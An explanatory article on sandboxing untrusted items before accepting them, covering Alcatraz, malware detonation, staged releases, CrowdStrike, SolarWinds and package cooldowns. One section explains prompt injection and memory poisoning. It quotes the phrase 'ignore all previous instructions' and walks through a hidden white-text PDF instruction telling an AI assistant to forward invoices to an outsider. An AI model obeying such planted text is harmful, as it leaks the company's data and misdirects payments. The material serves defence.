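# Testing new information in a sandbox before an agent accepts it

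## What does it mean to test information in isolation before accepting it?

Testing information in isolation is a security procedure for an agent that must take in material it does not yet trust. The agent keeps the new item apart from everything it relies on, tries it out where it can do no lasting damage, and accepts it only after seeing what it does. An agent here is any decision-maker that takes in information and acts on it, such as a program or an AI system. The item may be a file, a software update, a message, a set of training examples or a skill (an installable package of instructions, and often code, that teaches an AI agent a task).

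The procedure protects the agent's trusted state, which is everything the agent relies on later: its files, memory, installed skills and, in a system that learns, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The agent can still discard a bad item that is outside trusted state, but once the item gets in, it can do harm for months, even after everyone has forgotten where it came from.

### The four steps

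The four steps in testing information are to hold the item apart, run or read it in a sandbox, observe the effects, and then commit or discard. *Alcatraz* (Liang, Sun and colleagues), a paper about a tool of that name for trying out untrusted software, gives an example that needs all four. A user downloads a free program that makes photo albums. The program searches folders for pictures, writes album pages and thumbnails into the same folders, and can resize the originals. Its author is a stranger, who may have also made it add an entry to the file listing which cryptographic keys can open the user's account. The author could then log in without a password. A ban on all file changes would prevent this, but it would also stop the program from making the album.

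The user first quarantines the item, which means keeping it apart from trusted state, whether or not anyone runs it. Next comes a trial run, which means running, reading or learning from the item inside a sandbox to observe its effects. A sandbox is an environment whose contents can run but cannot change anything outside it, and any outside effect that the sandbox should have prevented is called an escape. In Alcatraz, the album program reads the user's real photographs, but every change it makes goes into a private copy of the files. This is called one-way isolation. Afterwards the user gets a list of the changed files and can compare the old and new versions to tell the changes they asked for, such as new album pages, from those they didn't, such as a new line in the login file.

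In the last step, a person, program or model acts as the judge and decides from the trial whether to commit. Committing means copying the item, or the results of its trial run, into trusted state. If the judge decides against it, the user deletes the private copy and the real files stay unchanged.

Committing the results requires less trust than committing the item. A user who keeps the finished album and deletes the program has to trust only the album, whereas installing the program lets it run again later, on other files, with nobody watching. An agent doesn't have this choice with a software update or a skill, because it wants the item itself.

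Users of Alcatraz don't have to specify correct or secure behaviour in advance, which Stony Brook University's project page describes as an important benefit. They run the program, look at the results and keep what they find acceptable. The difficulty is then in judging the results. Liang and colleagues concede that deciding whether to commit the changes takes some systems expertise, and a user who has never heard of the login file has no particular reason to question a change to it.

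### Sheep dips and sandboxes

Two older practices gave the procedure some of its vocabulary, and each of them leaves out part of it.

A "sheep dip" is a computer that checks incoming disks for viruses. Computer staff have used the name since at least the early 1990s, borrowing it from the trough of pesticide in which farmers dip new sheep before the animals join the flock. The original target was the boot sector virus, which hides in the part of a floppy disk that a computer runs as it starts up. Overton (1996) wrote in *Anti-Virus in the Corporate Arena* that viruses in the boot and partition sectors of floppy disks had until recently accounted for more than 80% of reported infections worldwide. In the routine described in *What is a sheep-dip?*, anyone who brings in a disk first takes it to a stand-alone PC, which scans it with antivirus software. If the scan finds a virus, the disk goes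 into quarantine; otherwise, it may go to other machines.

A sheep dip of this sort uses static inspection, which means checking an item's content without running it. Overton wrote that the main advantage of scanners was that they could detect a known virus before the infected file ran, and the main drawback was that they could not detect new or modified viruses. He estimated that scanners that looked for virus-like code in general, instead of known viruses, caught around 60–80% of the unknown ones. These scanners also sometimes flagged harmless files.

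In a fuller version of the practice, staff tried out new software for between a week and a month on a quarantine machine with the same hardware and software as the computers it protected. They could also set the machine's clock ahead to try to set off any virus that was waiting for a particular date. Such a date is one kind of trigger, a condition that must be met before a hostile item does harm. A phrase or some other event can also be a trigger.

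The word "sandbox" came into computing as a name for containing code rather than testing it. In an early technical use, *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) applied "sandboxing" to a way of running distrusted code inside a larger program. The system gives the distrusted code its own segment of memory. Before each risky write or jump, extra instructions overwrite the upper part of the target address with that segment's number, so a stray write always lands inside the segment. This protects the rest of the program from damage, but it does not detect the bad address or show the user whether the code was faulty or hostile.

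Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, used the word "sandbox" in something closer to its present sense. Their system, Janus, confines the programs that a web browser uses to display downloaded documents. It intercepts each program's requests to the operating system and refuses any that its rules do not explicitly allow. Janus keeps the program confined for as long as it runs, so it does not need to determine whether the program is safe.

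Designers have long had to choose between a lightweight, disposable sandbox and one that keeps a long-term association with the program inside. *A Flexible Containment Mechanism for Executing Untrusted Code* lists this choice among its design questions. A trial run calls for the disposable kind. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC 44*, which gives the text of a control from a US government catalogue of security measures, describes a "detonation chamber" in which organisations open email attachments, run suspicious applications and follow links to identify malicious code quickly, before it reaches users. The text expressly distinguishes this from maintaining an environment for a long time to observe attackers.

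The three methods fail in different ways. Static inspection misses whatever the inspector does not recognise. Permanent confinement still protects the system when everyone has misjudged the program, but it withholds freedom that might have made the program more useful. A trial run can expose a previously unknown hostile program, but only if the program does something hostile during the trial, and the protection ends once the program is accepted. An organisation can combine all three by scanning a program, running it in a trial if it passes, and continuing to restrict it after installation.

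### When data acts like code

Documents, like programs, can need testing in isolation, because a document can take actions when another program interprets it. Goldberg and colleagues gave the example of ghostscript, a viewer for PostScript documents. The viewer implements a full programming language with complete access to the user's files, so viewing a page means running a program that somebody else wrote. Older versions of ghostscript allowed a malicious document to start other programs and to read or alter files.

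Office documents also began to carry executable code when word processors added macros, small programs stored inside a document to automate tasks. Overton warned in 1996 that the boundary between data and executable code was "getting mighty blurred", and expected macro viruses to become the main threat to company data. Macro viruses spread by every route people used to share documents, and they ran on any operating system that ran the word processor.

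This can happen even when a file format doesn't contain a programming language. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program has reserved memory for, and the excess can overwrite neighbouring memory so that the computer runs part of the data as code. In SQL injection, someone types part of a database command into an ordinary form, and the database runs it. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, traced both attacks to the same underlying issue, which is that the system executes "data" supplied by an attacker as an instruction.

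Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, as a parameterised query, so the database engine can never read the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whether that text came from its operator or from a stranger. Prompt injection exploits this by getting a model to follow instructions in text it was meant to read as data. NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

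An attacker can inject instructions into a model without talking to it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes direct attacks, in which someone types "ignore all previous instructions" into a chat, from indirect ones, in which the malicious instructions are in a web page or document that an unsuspecting user asks the model to summarise. The guidance singles out assistants with access to email, files, calendars or business systems, where an injection can expose data or trigger unauthorised actions. For such an assistant, reading a message carries some of the risk that running a program carries for a PC, so the second of the four steps covers reading as well as running.

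### Harm on contact and harm by belief

The threats in the last few paragraphs all do harm by making the agent act as soon as it encounters them. For example, a document might alter a file when a viewer opens it, or a model might send an email after reading a page. A sandbox works well against these threats because the action happens where it can do no damage and leaves a trace for the judge to find.

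Information can also do harm when it is false and the agent believes it. The agent may read a false statement without anything unusual happening, store it along with true ones, and weeks later make a decision that would be sensible if the statement were true. Schneier (2000) called attacks of this kind semantic and described them as the third wave of network attacks, after physical attacks on computers and wires and "syntactic" attacks on flaws in software. Semantic attacks target the way people give meaning to content, and they work because people tend to believe what they read. Schneier had human readers in mind, but an AI agent that keeps notes on what it reads is vulnerable to them too.

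A sandbox gives little help in deciding whether a statement is true, because that depends on facts outside the sandbox. But the judge can observe the effect of accepting the statement.

Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's long-term memory to mislead the agent later. The content may be a hidden instruction, a false fact, or both.

### An email about a bank account

Suppose a company's AI assistant reads the accounts department's mail, keeps a long-term memory of suppliers, and prepares payments. An email arrives under the name of a regular supplier. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to pay all future invoices into the new account, whose details are in the attached PDF. The assistant has the old account number in its memory.

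The mail system first quarantines the message and its attachment. The assistant's memory doesn't change, and a payment due that afternoon either goes to the old account or waits.

For the trial run, a copy of the assistant reads the email and the PDF in a sandbox. The copy has a duplicate of the memory, so it responds as the real assistant would. It also has stand-ins for the email and payment tools, which record every request without carrying it out. If the copy could send real mail, a hostile message could cause harm during the test, which would be an escape.

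The judge looks at what the copy did. In one version of the story, the PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The copy obeys, and the stand-in for the email tool records the attempt. The trial has exposed the attack without harming the company, while a person glancing at the PDF would have missed the hidden text. The judge discards the message and warns the staff.

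In another version, the email contains no hidden text. The copy reads it and only replaces the old account number with the new one in its duplicate memory. The record would be exactly the same whether the email came from a thief or from a supplier that really had changed banks.

The trial still showed the judge that committing this message would send the next payment, and every one after it, to a different account, so the message deserves more care than a newsletter or a change of office hours. But the judge cannot learn from the sandbox who owns that account. Someone has to phone the supplier on a number the company had before the email came. Until then, the judge can leave the message in quarantine or record in the assistant's memory only that an email on this date announced a new account and that nobody has confirmed it. A judge who took the uneventful trial as confirmation would send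 the money to the thief, even though the sandbox had worked as intended.

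## How does computer security try out incoming files and programs?

Alcatraz, which runs on Linux, isolates an untrusted program by intercepting its requests to the operating system. A program must make such a request, known as a system call, to change a file.

Requests that only read something go through to the real system, so the photo album program finds the user's actual pictures, settings and installed software, and behaves much as it would in normal use. For requests that would change something, Liang and colleagues describe two options, restriction and redirection.

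### Restriction and redirection

Restriction means that Alcatraz doesn't carry out the request, and either returns an error or falsely reports success. This is easy to build, because the designer only needs a list of the requests that can change the system, but it stops most programs from working. A program that writes a file often needs to read the same content back later. If Alcatraz reported that it had saved the thumbnails when it hadn't, the album program would fail when it tried to put them on a page. A hostile program could also detect the blocking by writing a file and trying to read it back.

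Redirection means making the change in a place that nothing outside the sandbox uses. When the album program first tries to resize a picture, Alcatraz copies the picture into a private storage area and lets the program resize the copy. From then on, Alcatraz sends all the program's reads and writes for that picture to the copy. The program still reads unchanged pictures from the real disk, so Alcatraz doesn't have to duplicate the whole disk. Programmers call this technique copy-on-write.

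Later reads have to go to the copy too, or the program would resize a picture and then find it at its old size. Creating a file also changes the contents of the folder it is in. If the album program writes a new page and then lists the folder, the new page must appear even though the real folder doesn't contain it. Alcatraz builds the list from the real folder's contents, leaving out any files the program has deleted and adding those it has created.

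When Alcatraz can't provide a safe copy, it restricts what the program can do. It blocks requests to interfere with programs outside the sandbox, set the system clock or load new components into the operating system. Network traffic is harder to handle because nobody can take back a message that has left the computer. Alcatraz can allow queries to services that only give out information, and it can connect the program to a server running in another sandbox. Liang and colleagues also suggest an email stand-in that would accept outgoing messages and deliver them only when the user commits. The stand-in wouldn't work for a program that needs a reply before it can continue.

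The design protects the integrity of the user's files but not their confidentiality. The album program could read the user's private letters and, if the user had also given it access to the web, send them to its author during the trial. The author would still have the letters even if the user then discarded the program's changes.

### Inspecting the changes

The user inspects the changes listed in Alcatraz's summary by opening the files with ordinary tools, such as an image viewer or a program that compares texts. These tools should run outside the sandbox, with permission to read its contents but not to change them. A hostile program inside the sandbox could alter the settings that determine which program starts when the user types a command. A user trying to open an image viewer could then unknowingly run the attacker's imitation of one, which could show an innocent picture.

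Liang and colleagues tested the procedure on a real album program, Picturepages, after adding an attack that put a new key in the login file. They found the change easy to spot and discarded the run. Because they had planted the attack and knew which file to check, the test doesn't show how often an ordinary user would notice it. In another test, they installed the Mozilla browser and deliberately gave the wrong folder. The summary showed many new files in a system folder where they did not belong. The researchers discarded the installation, repeated it with the right folder, visited several websites to check that the browser worked, and committed it.

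Inspecting a program's results can catch some faults that access rules miss. For example, a program that compresses files needs permission to overwrite them. If it replaces a file with useless data, it has destroyed the file without breaking the rules, but the user can discover this by trying to open the result.

Liang and colleagues warn users that a clean trial doesn't prove a program is safe, since some malicious programs detect a sandbox and act harmlessly inside it. They advise running an untrusted program inside Alcatraz every time and committing only its results.

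### When the real files change during the trial

The user and other programs keep using the real files during the trial. By the time the user decides to commit, some files that the untrusted program read may have changed. Alcatraz could prevent this by freezing the real files, but then the trial would disrupt the rest of the computer, which the sandbox is meant to avoid.

Liang and colleagues adapted methods that database designers use for a similar problem, when several people change the same records at once. Let S stand for everything the program did in the sandbox, and H for everything that happened on the host, the real system, during the same period. R(S) and W(S) are the sets of files that the program read and wrote, and R(H) and W(H) are the same sets for the host. Alcatraz uses these sets to decide when it can commit automatically, without asking the user to sort out conflicts.

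The strictest criterion they considered is noninterference. It requires that neither side wrote any file that the other side read or wrote:

R(S) ∩ W(H) = ∅

R(H) ∩ W(S) = ∅

W(S) ∩ W(H) = ∅

Each line means that the two sets have no file in common. The results are easy to understand, but noninterference rejects many harmless cases. Suppose the user crops a photograph at 10:02 and the album program first reads it at 10:05. The program has used the cropped version, so the album is up to date. Noninterference still forbids an automatic commit, because the program read a file that the user had changed during the trial.

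Serializability, which is common in databases, is more permissive. It requires only that the result be the same as if S and H had happened one after the other, in either order. This can surprise the user. Suppose the album program improves a photograph in the sandbox while someone deletes the original outside. The system could treat the improvement as having happened before the deletion, so the user would approve and commit the improved photograph, then find that it no longer existed.

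Alcatraz uses a criterion called atomic execution, which allows only the order in which H comes first. The result must be the same as if the whole trial had happened instantly at the moment of commit. For each file the program read, Alcatraz checks that the first reading came after the last change to the file on the host. The photograph that the user cropped at 10:02 and the program read at 10:05 passes. If the user crops it again at 10:10, the check fails, because a program starting at the moment of commit would read a different picture. Alcatraz does not need to monitor the rest of the computer for this check, since Unix systems already record when each file last changed.

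Alcatraz treats adding a line to the end of a file as reading the file and then writing it. Without this rule, a commit could erase lines that another program had added in the meantime. But the rule would also cause frequent conflicts over log files, which many programs write to, so Alcatraz can merge the two versions of a log if both sides only added lines at the end.

If the check fails, Alcatraz lists the files in conflict and the user has three choices:

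- **Abort:** The user discards the results, which makes sense if the changes outside have made them useless.
- **Retry:** The user runs the program again in a new sandbox. This will probably work if the conflict came from something infrequent, such as a scheduled maintenance job.
- **Resolve:** The user examines the conflicting files and decides what the merged versions should contain.

Liang and colleagues upgraded a web server in the sandbox while the old server stayed available to visitors. The new server worked, but its log files conflicted with those on the host. They resolved the conflict themselves by leaving out the sandbox's versions of the logs and committing everything else.

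The commit criterion only checks that the results are consistent with the current state of the real system. If nobody else has changed the login file during the trial, an attacker's new key will pass, and only the user's inspection can stop it.

### The overhead of isolation

Liang and colleagues built Alcatraz in two versions. The user-level version runs as an ordinary program, so people can use it without an administrator's permission. Liang and colleagues put its typical overhead at about 100%, so programs take roughly twice as long. In *One-way Isolation*, Sun, Liang and colleagues had also reported overheads above 100% in some instances for the earlier user-level tool. They developed the other version, which works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and typically adds less than 10% overhead.

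The detailed measurements in *Alcatraz* put the user-level version below 100% on every task, and the kernel version above 10% on some:

| Task | Extra time or lost performance, user-level version | Extra time or lost performance, kernel version |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a large document or packing a folder into an archive | 30–80% | 3–12% |
| Serving web pages | about 40% | about 2% |
| Creating, reading, changing and deleting many files | 34% | 18% |
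| Building a large software package | about 60% | under 2% |

These figures come from computers of the early 2000s, so they are a better guide to the difference between the two designs than to the overhead on a modern machine. Alcatraz commits changes by copying the final state of the files instead of repeating every step that led to it. In the test with many files, this took 0.07 seconds, compared with 225 seconds for replaying a full log.

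The user-level version also reproduces the real system less accurately. For example, if a program gives itself permission to enter a folder, this version records the new permission in private storage, but the operating system still applies the old permission and refuses entry. The kernel version doesn't have this problem.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk. A program inside it normally can't read or change the user's real files. This would protect the private letters from the album program, but the user would have to copy the photographs into the virtual machine before the program could use them.

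Liang and colleagues give several reasons why virtual machines are less suitable for trying out a program on one's own system. Duplicating the user's computer takes time, and the copy goes out of date whenever the user updates software or changes a setting. Inspecting the program's changes is also harder. The user can't rely on tools inside the virtual machine if the program may have taken it over. Tools outside can examine its disk, but they show the program's changes mixed in with those made by everything else running there, including the operating system. Users also have to do without shared network folders, because any change to them would immediately affect the outside world.

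These drawbacks matter less to a company that tests email attachments for thousands of customers. It cannot reproduce every recipient's computer, and it has good reason to keep hostile files away from its customers' data. It also has no use for the files an attachment creates during the trial, since it only needs to decide whether to deliver the attachment.

### Detonating attachments and suspected malware

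Microsoft's Safe Attachments service "detonates" email attachments, which means it opens them in a virtual environment before the recipient gets them. An ordinary scanner checks the attachments for malware first. If Safe Attachments detects something harmful, by default it quarantines the message and blocks later copies of it. Normally only an administrator can then release the message. Microsoft also detonates files in shared online folders, and tries known passwords on any that are locked.

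Sandboxes for suspected malware mainly record system calls. An analyst can use these to see which files the program opened or changed, which other programs it started, which computers it contacted, and what it altered in the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). Some research sandboxes also record which parts of the program's code ran, which helps distinguish new behaviour from repetition. For example, a program that encrypts a thousand documents makes many thousands of system calls, but most come from the same few lines of code.

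The judge then has to turn the record into a verdict. One method is to score the program on its suspicious actions. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 experiment that measured how long 3,320 malware samples had to run before the Cuckoo sandbox gave them a malicious score of five. Of these, 82% needed less than a minute. Another method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples, on the system calls of known harmless and malicious programs. Security companies may use either method or both, but Küchler and colleagues knew of none that had disclosed the details of its system.

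People can also do the judging, though this takes longer. In a test for *GView* (2024), a paper about a file analysis tool, analysts had to label 100 Windows programs as malicious or benign. Running a program in the sandbox took about 7.5 minutes on average, not including the time an analyst spent on the results. The paper concludes that neither static inspection nor a trial run is enough by itself for a proper analysis.

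### How long a detonation should last

The length of the trial largely determines how many files a company can test. A virtual machine that spends three minutes on each file can test at most 480 a day, so a company receiving 200,000 files a day needs more than 400 machines. At fifteen minutes per file, it would need more than 2,000. Static inspection doesn't have this problem, as Severi et al. (2018) point out, but malware authors can easily defeat it by disguising their code. Close monitoring also slows a trial. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,000 malware samples took on average 125% longer to run with monitoring than without it.

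To find out how long companies run files, Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds. They submitted it to VirusTotal, a website that shares suspicious files with many security companies, and to other online sandboxes. Over the next month it ran in 32 sandboxes. Twenty-three ran it once for between 30 seconds and four minutes, and five ran it several times for two to three minutes each. The other four shortened the program's pauses to reveal more of its behaviour in the same time.

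Küchler and colleagues ran about 100,000 Windows programs, some 86,000 of them malicious, for up to fifteen minutes each. The sandbox had an internet connection and simulated simple user activity. They divided each program's code into basic blocks, short sequences of instructions that run together, and recorded when each block first ran. Of all the blocks that ran during the fifteen minutes, 98% had run within the first two. Many programs continued to make system calls after that, but mostly from code that had already run. The first two minutes were also the most useful to the classifier they trained.

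This is good evidence for short trials, but the 98% is a share of only the code that ran, which on average was about a fifth of a program's code. For example, Blackmoon, a family of malware aimed at online banking, tries to insert its code into particular programs, and it stopped when it didn't find any of them in the sandbox. A longer trial would not have helped, but a trial on a close copy of the intended victim's computer might have.

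Küchler and colleagues also left out about a tenth of the samples because they showed too little activity, so the results describe only malware that ran successfully. Of the malicious programs studied, 3.1% paused for more than three minutes and 2.3% for more than ten. The researchers estimated that a company whose sandboxes don't skip such pauses would miss 2–3% of samples completely. That estimate covers only one simple way of avoiding detection, and *MLRan* (2025) notes that many ransomware samples also change their behaviour or stop when they detect a sandbox.

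A more recent study of 111,747 malware samples by researchers at three Chinese universities reached a similar conclusion. They counted recognised attack techniques as well as code and system calls. More than 90% of the useful information appeared in the first three minutes, according to Higher Education Press' *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026), a press release about the study. The probability of learning anything new was 9.2% after three minutes and 5.6% after ten. The researchers recommend running samples for three to five minutes.

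How long a sandbox should run a file also depends on the purpose of the test. Küchler and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment that ran malware for up to an hour and, in the first five minutes, observed only 23.6% of the network addresses it contacted. A mail service can reject a file as soon as the file takes one clearly hostile action, but an investigator who wants to find all the attacker's servers needs to run it for longer.

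None of these studies measured what share of hostile attachments a commercial mail service catches. Küchler and colleagues used malicious samples that at least five antivirus products had already flagged. Their results show how soon known malware starts behaving maliciously, but not how often running a file in a sandbox detects an attack that no scanner recognises.

### Delays to email

Users notice detonation mainly because their email arrives late. Microsoft says detonation typically takes no more than 15 minutes but can take longer. Dartmouth's help page *Frequently Asked Questions About Safe Attachments* cites Microsoft for an average delay of four minutes and warns that some attachments may take up to 30. The technology news site Petri reported that some customers had delays of 10 to 15 minutes. These figures all come from Microsoft or its customers, not from an independent test.

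Microsoft reduces the inconvenience with an option called Dynamic Delivery. The recipient gets the text of the message immediately, with a placeholder for each attachment. They can preview most PDFs and Office documents in a safe mode, and the original becomes available once the service finds it safe. *Safe attachments*, design guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, specifies this option. Dynamic Delivery works because people read a message and open its attachment in separate steps.

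### Rebuilding a file from permitted parts

In content disarm and reconstruction, software takes an incoming file apart, keeps only the components that the organisation's rules allow, and builds a new file from them. The recipient opens only the new file, so the software doesn't need to decide whether the original is malicious.

Products differ in how much they remove. Some turn every document into a flat PDF, which preserves its appearance but makes it hard to edit. Others keep the original file type and strip out active content, such as macros. The most ambitious approach is to keep active content working while removing anything dangerous, which requires much more care in deciding what to allow.

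This method can stop an attack that nobody has seen before, because it doesn't have to recognise the attack to remove the part of the file that carries it. It also stops malware that would have appeared harmless during a trial. The disadvantage is that it removes harmless macros too, so an accountant whose spreadsheet depends on one may receive a file that no longer calculates anything. The method is also of little use for software, which can't run without its executable code.

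Software that rebuilds a file normally keeps ordinary text, so a thief's new bank account number would remain in the rebuilt file. Hidden instructions to an AI assistant may remain too, if the software keeps text that a person can't see.

### Browser isolation

Browser isolation protects users from hostile web pages by running the browser on a remote server or in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The user sees the page and can click and type as usual, but any code in the page runs in the isolated environment. At the end of the session, the system deletes that environment or resets it to a clean state.

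As with content disarm and reconstruction, browser isolation doesn't require anyone to decide whether a page is hostile. It is closer to permanent confinement than to a trial run, because the page never becomes part of trusted state. This suits web browsing, since people usually want to read a page once and don't need to keep it. However, every person online needs a separate browser environment. In 2018 the US Defense Information Systems Agency asked suppliers about a service that could handle around 60% of its 3.1 million users at the same time.

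Users can view a downloaded document inside the isolated browser, but if they want to keep it on their own computer, the organisation again has to choose whether to detonate it, rebuild it or take the risk. Browser isolation also can't prevent users from giving information away. Someone who types a password into a convincing copy of their bank's website sends it to the thief, wherever the browser is running.

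## Why are software updates held back and released in stages?

Software publishers test updates before release, but they can't test every combination of hardware, settings and other programs that customers have. An update that works on the test machines may still fail on a customer's. Many publishers therefore use a staged release, in which they send a new version to a small share of customers and check for problems before sending it to everyone else. Customers can also hold updates back by refusing any version that has been public for less than, say, a week.

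### The steps of a staged release

A staged release usually goes like this:

1. The publisher installs the update on its own test machines and runs automated tests.
2. It sends the update to a small first group of real machines, often called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.
3. Those machines send back reports of crashes, errors and slow performance, and a monitoring program compares them with reports from machines that still have the old version.
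4. If nothing looks wrong after a set period, known as bake time, the publisher sends the update to a larger group, or ring, and checks again.
5. If something does look wrong, the publisher stops the release and returns the affected machines to the old version, which is called rollback.

Releasing an update to a first group is a trial run on real machines without a sandbox, so if the update deletes a customer's files, they are gone. The publisher limits the damage by keeping the group small. If the group is 1% of a million computers, a fault that would have stopped all of them stops only ten thousand. Although riskier than a laboratory test, the trial is more realistic, because customers are using the computers for their ordinary work. The group also has to be varied. If it consists only of the publisher's own staff, who probably have similar laptops, it may not include the one model of printer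 that the update breaks.

Rollback is less thorough than discarding a trial in Alcatraz, which never changes the real files. Rollback restores the old program, but it can't take back data that the new one has sent, and it may not repair a database that the new one has damaged. It also requires a machine that can still start up and receive instructions, so some phones and laptops keep the old system in a separate part of their storage and return to it if the new one fails to start.

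### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the software installed on each computer, runs partly inside the Windows kernel. This lets the sensor detect and block malicious programs early, but it also allows a fault in the sensor to crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain code, and CrowdStrike puts each Windows version through a long series of tests, including Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns that the sensor uses to recognize suspicious activity. These need to go out quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that such a file is "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel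 driver".

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new category of pattern to the sensor, for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing value because every pattern CrowdStrike tried had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard. The new category also passed a stress test, and the first several pattern files worked on customers' machines.

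CrowdStrike released another update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update contained two new patterns, one of which required an actual comparison in the 21st field. An automatic validator had checked the patterns against the definition, which specified 21 values, and passed them. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory it was not allowed to read, and crashed Windows. The update put more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

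The validator inspected the file statically, comparing it with an incorrect description of the sensor. CrowdStrike had run an earlier pattern of the same category in its test environment, but didn't run each new one there. Even a brief trial would probably have exposed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, which happens routinely.

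CrowdStrike also sent the file out without releasing it in stages. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but computers that crashed each time they started couldn't stay running long enough to fetch the correction. In many companies, staff had to repair machines one at a time. By July 29, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update.

CrowdStrike addressed this fault by changing the sensor to supply 21 values and check the length of the list before reading from it. The software that builds the sensor now checks that the numbers agree. The company also tests every new pattern, instead of relying on a test of the first one in each category. A pattern that passes goes to canary machines and then to successively wider rings, with bake time after each step. CrowdStrike rolls it back if problems appear. Customers can choose where and when they receive pattern files.

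Whether a file was code or data made little difference to the risk. A pattern file contains no program, but it determines what a program in the kernel does next, much as a PostScript document determines what its viewer does.

### SolarWinds, 2020

CrowdStrike's update accidentally crashed computers almost immediately, which is the kind of failure a staged release is best at catching. In the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, someone hid malicious code in an update that otherwise worked normally.

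SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion from its source code and added a backdoor, a hidden way to control the program from outside. SolarWinds then signed the updates and distributed them from March 2020. A digital signature shows that a file came from its publisher and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. These signatures were genuine because the attackers had added the backdoor before SolarWinds signed the updates.

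Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected version of Orion. The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, then looked for security tools and signs that it was on a test network. If it found any, it stayed inactive. Otherwise, it contacted the attackers in messages that resembled Orion's normal traffic. The attackers broke further into only a small share of the networks, which US officials later counted as belonging to about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

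A customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would have seen Orion working normally. A staged release would also have gone smoothly, since health checks look for crashes and errors and the backdoor caused none. A three-week test would have outlasted the backdoor's delay before activating, but might still have missed it because of its other checks. Customers who waited for someone else to find the problem would have waited about nine months, until the security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network.

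### Waiting periods for open-source packages

Most software uses packages, which are pieces of code that other people have written and published. Programmers download them from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, using a program called a package manager. A project may depend on hundreds of packages, so many teams use a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot, which looks for new versions and proposes updates.

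On package registries such as npm, a new version is available worldwide within seconds of publication. In September 2025, an attacker stole an npm maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 2 billion a week. The added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser application that loaded it. npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours, which was fast, but an update tool needs only minutes to propose a new version.

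A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the package manager or update tool ignore any version younger than a set age. This quarantines the new version, but the user doesn't test it and instead relies on somebody else to examine it in the meantime.

In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025), security engineer William Woodruff examined ten past attacks and found that in eight of them, attackers had less than a week before someone caught them. He concluded that waiting seven days before installing new releases would have kept most of these attacks from reaching users, and estimated that it would reduce exposure by 80–90%. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and says a waiting period could have filtered out most of them.

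Woodruff called his own sample very small. The lists also contain only attacks that someone discovered, so they probably make attacks look shorter-lived than they are. One reader objected that the data came from before the defence was common, and that attackers would adapt by writing code that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed. Woodruff accepted that the figure describes the past and that every defence weakens over time. But he pointed out that attackers already want to stay undetected as long as possible, and that this is hard in a popular package because so many people look at it.

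Several attacks in 2026 were still short. The malicious versions of LiteLLM lasted about 40 minutes, axios about three hours, and TanStack about half an hour. This suggests that many attackers haven't adapted yet, though these examples wouldn't include a malicious package that is still dormant.

Waiting is less effective against attacks that stay hidden for longer. The backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, went undiscovered for about five weeks in 2024, until a user of a pre-release version of Debian Linux noticed that logging in had become slower. GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The SolarWinds attack combined a dormant backdoor with a compromised build system.

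### Which tools now have a minimum age

Package managers adopted the idea quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, counted five JavaScript tools that added it within six months, and could not recall competing tools ever adopting a feature together like this before.

| Package manager | Language | Minimum age available since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm and Yarn | JavaScript | September 2025 |
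| Bun | JavaScript | October 2025 |
| uv | Python | December 2025 |
| pip | Python | January 2026, at first only as a fixed cut-off date |
| npm | JavaScript | February 2026 |
| Bundler | Ruby | June 2026 |
| Mamba | Python, R and others | August 2026 |
| Cargo | Rust | August 2026, in experimental form |

At Nesbitt's last update, the feature was still being discussed for Go, Composer (for PHP) and Dart. He found no discussion of it for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager.

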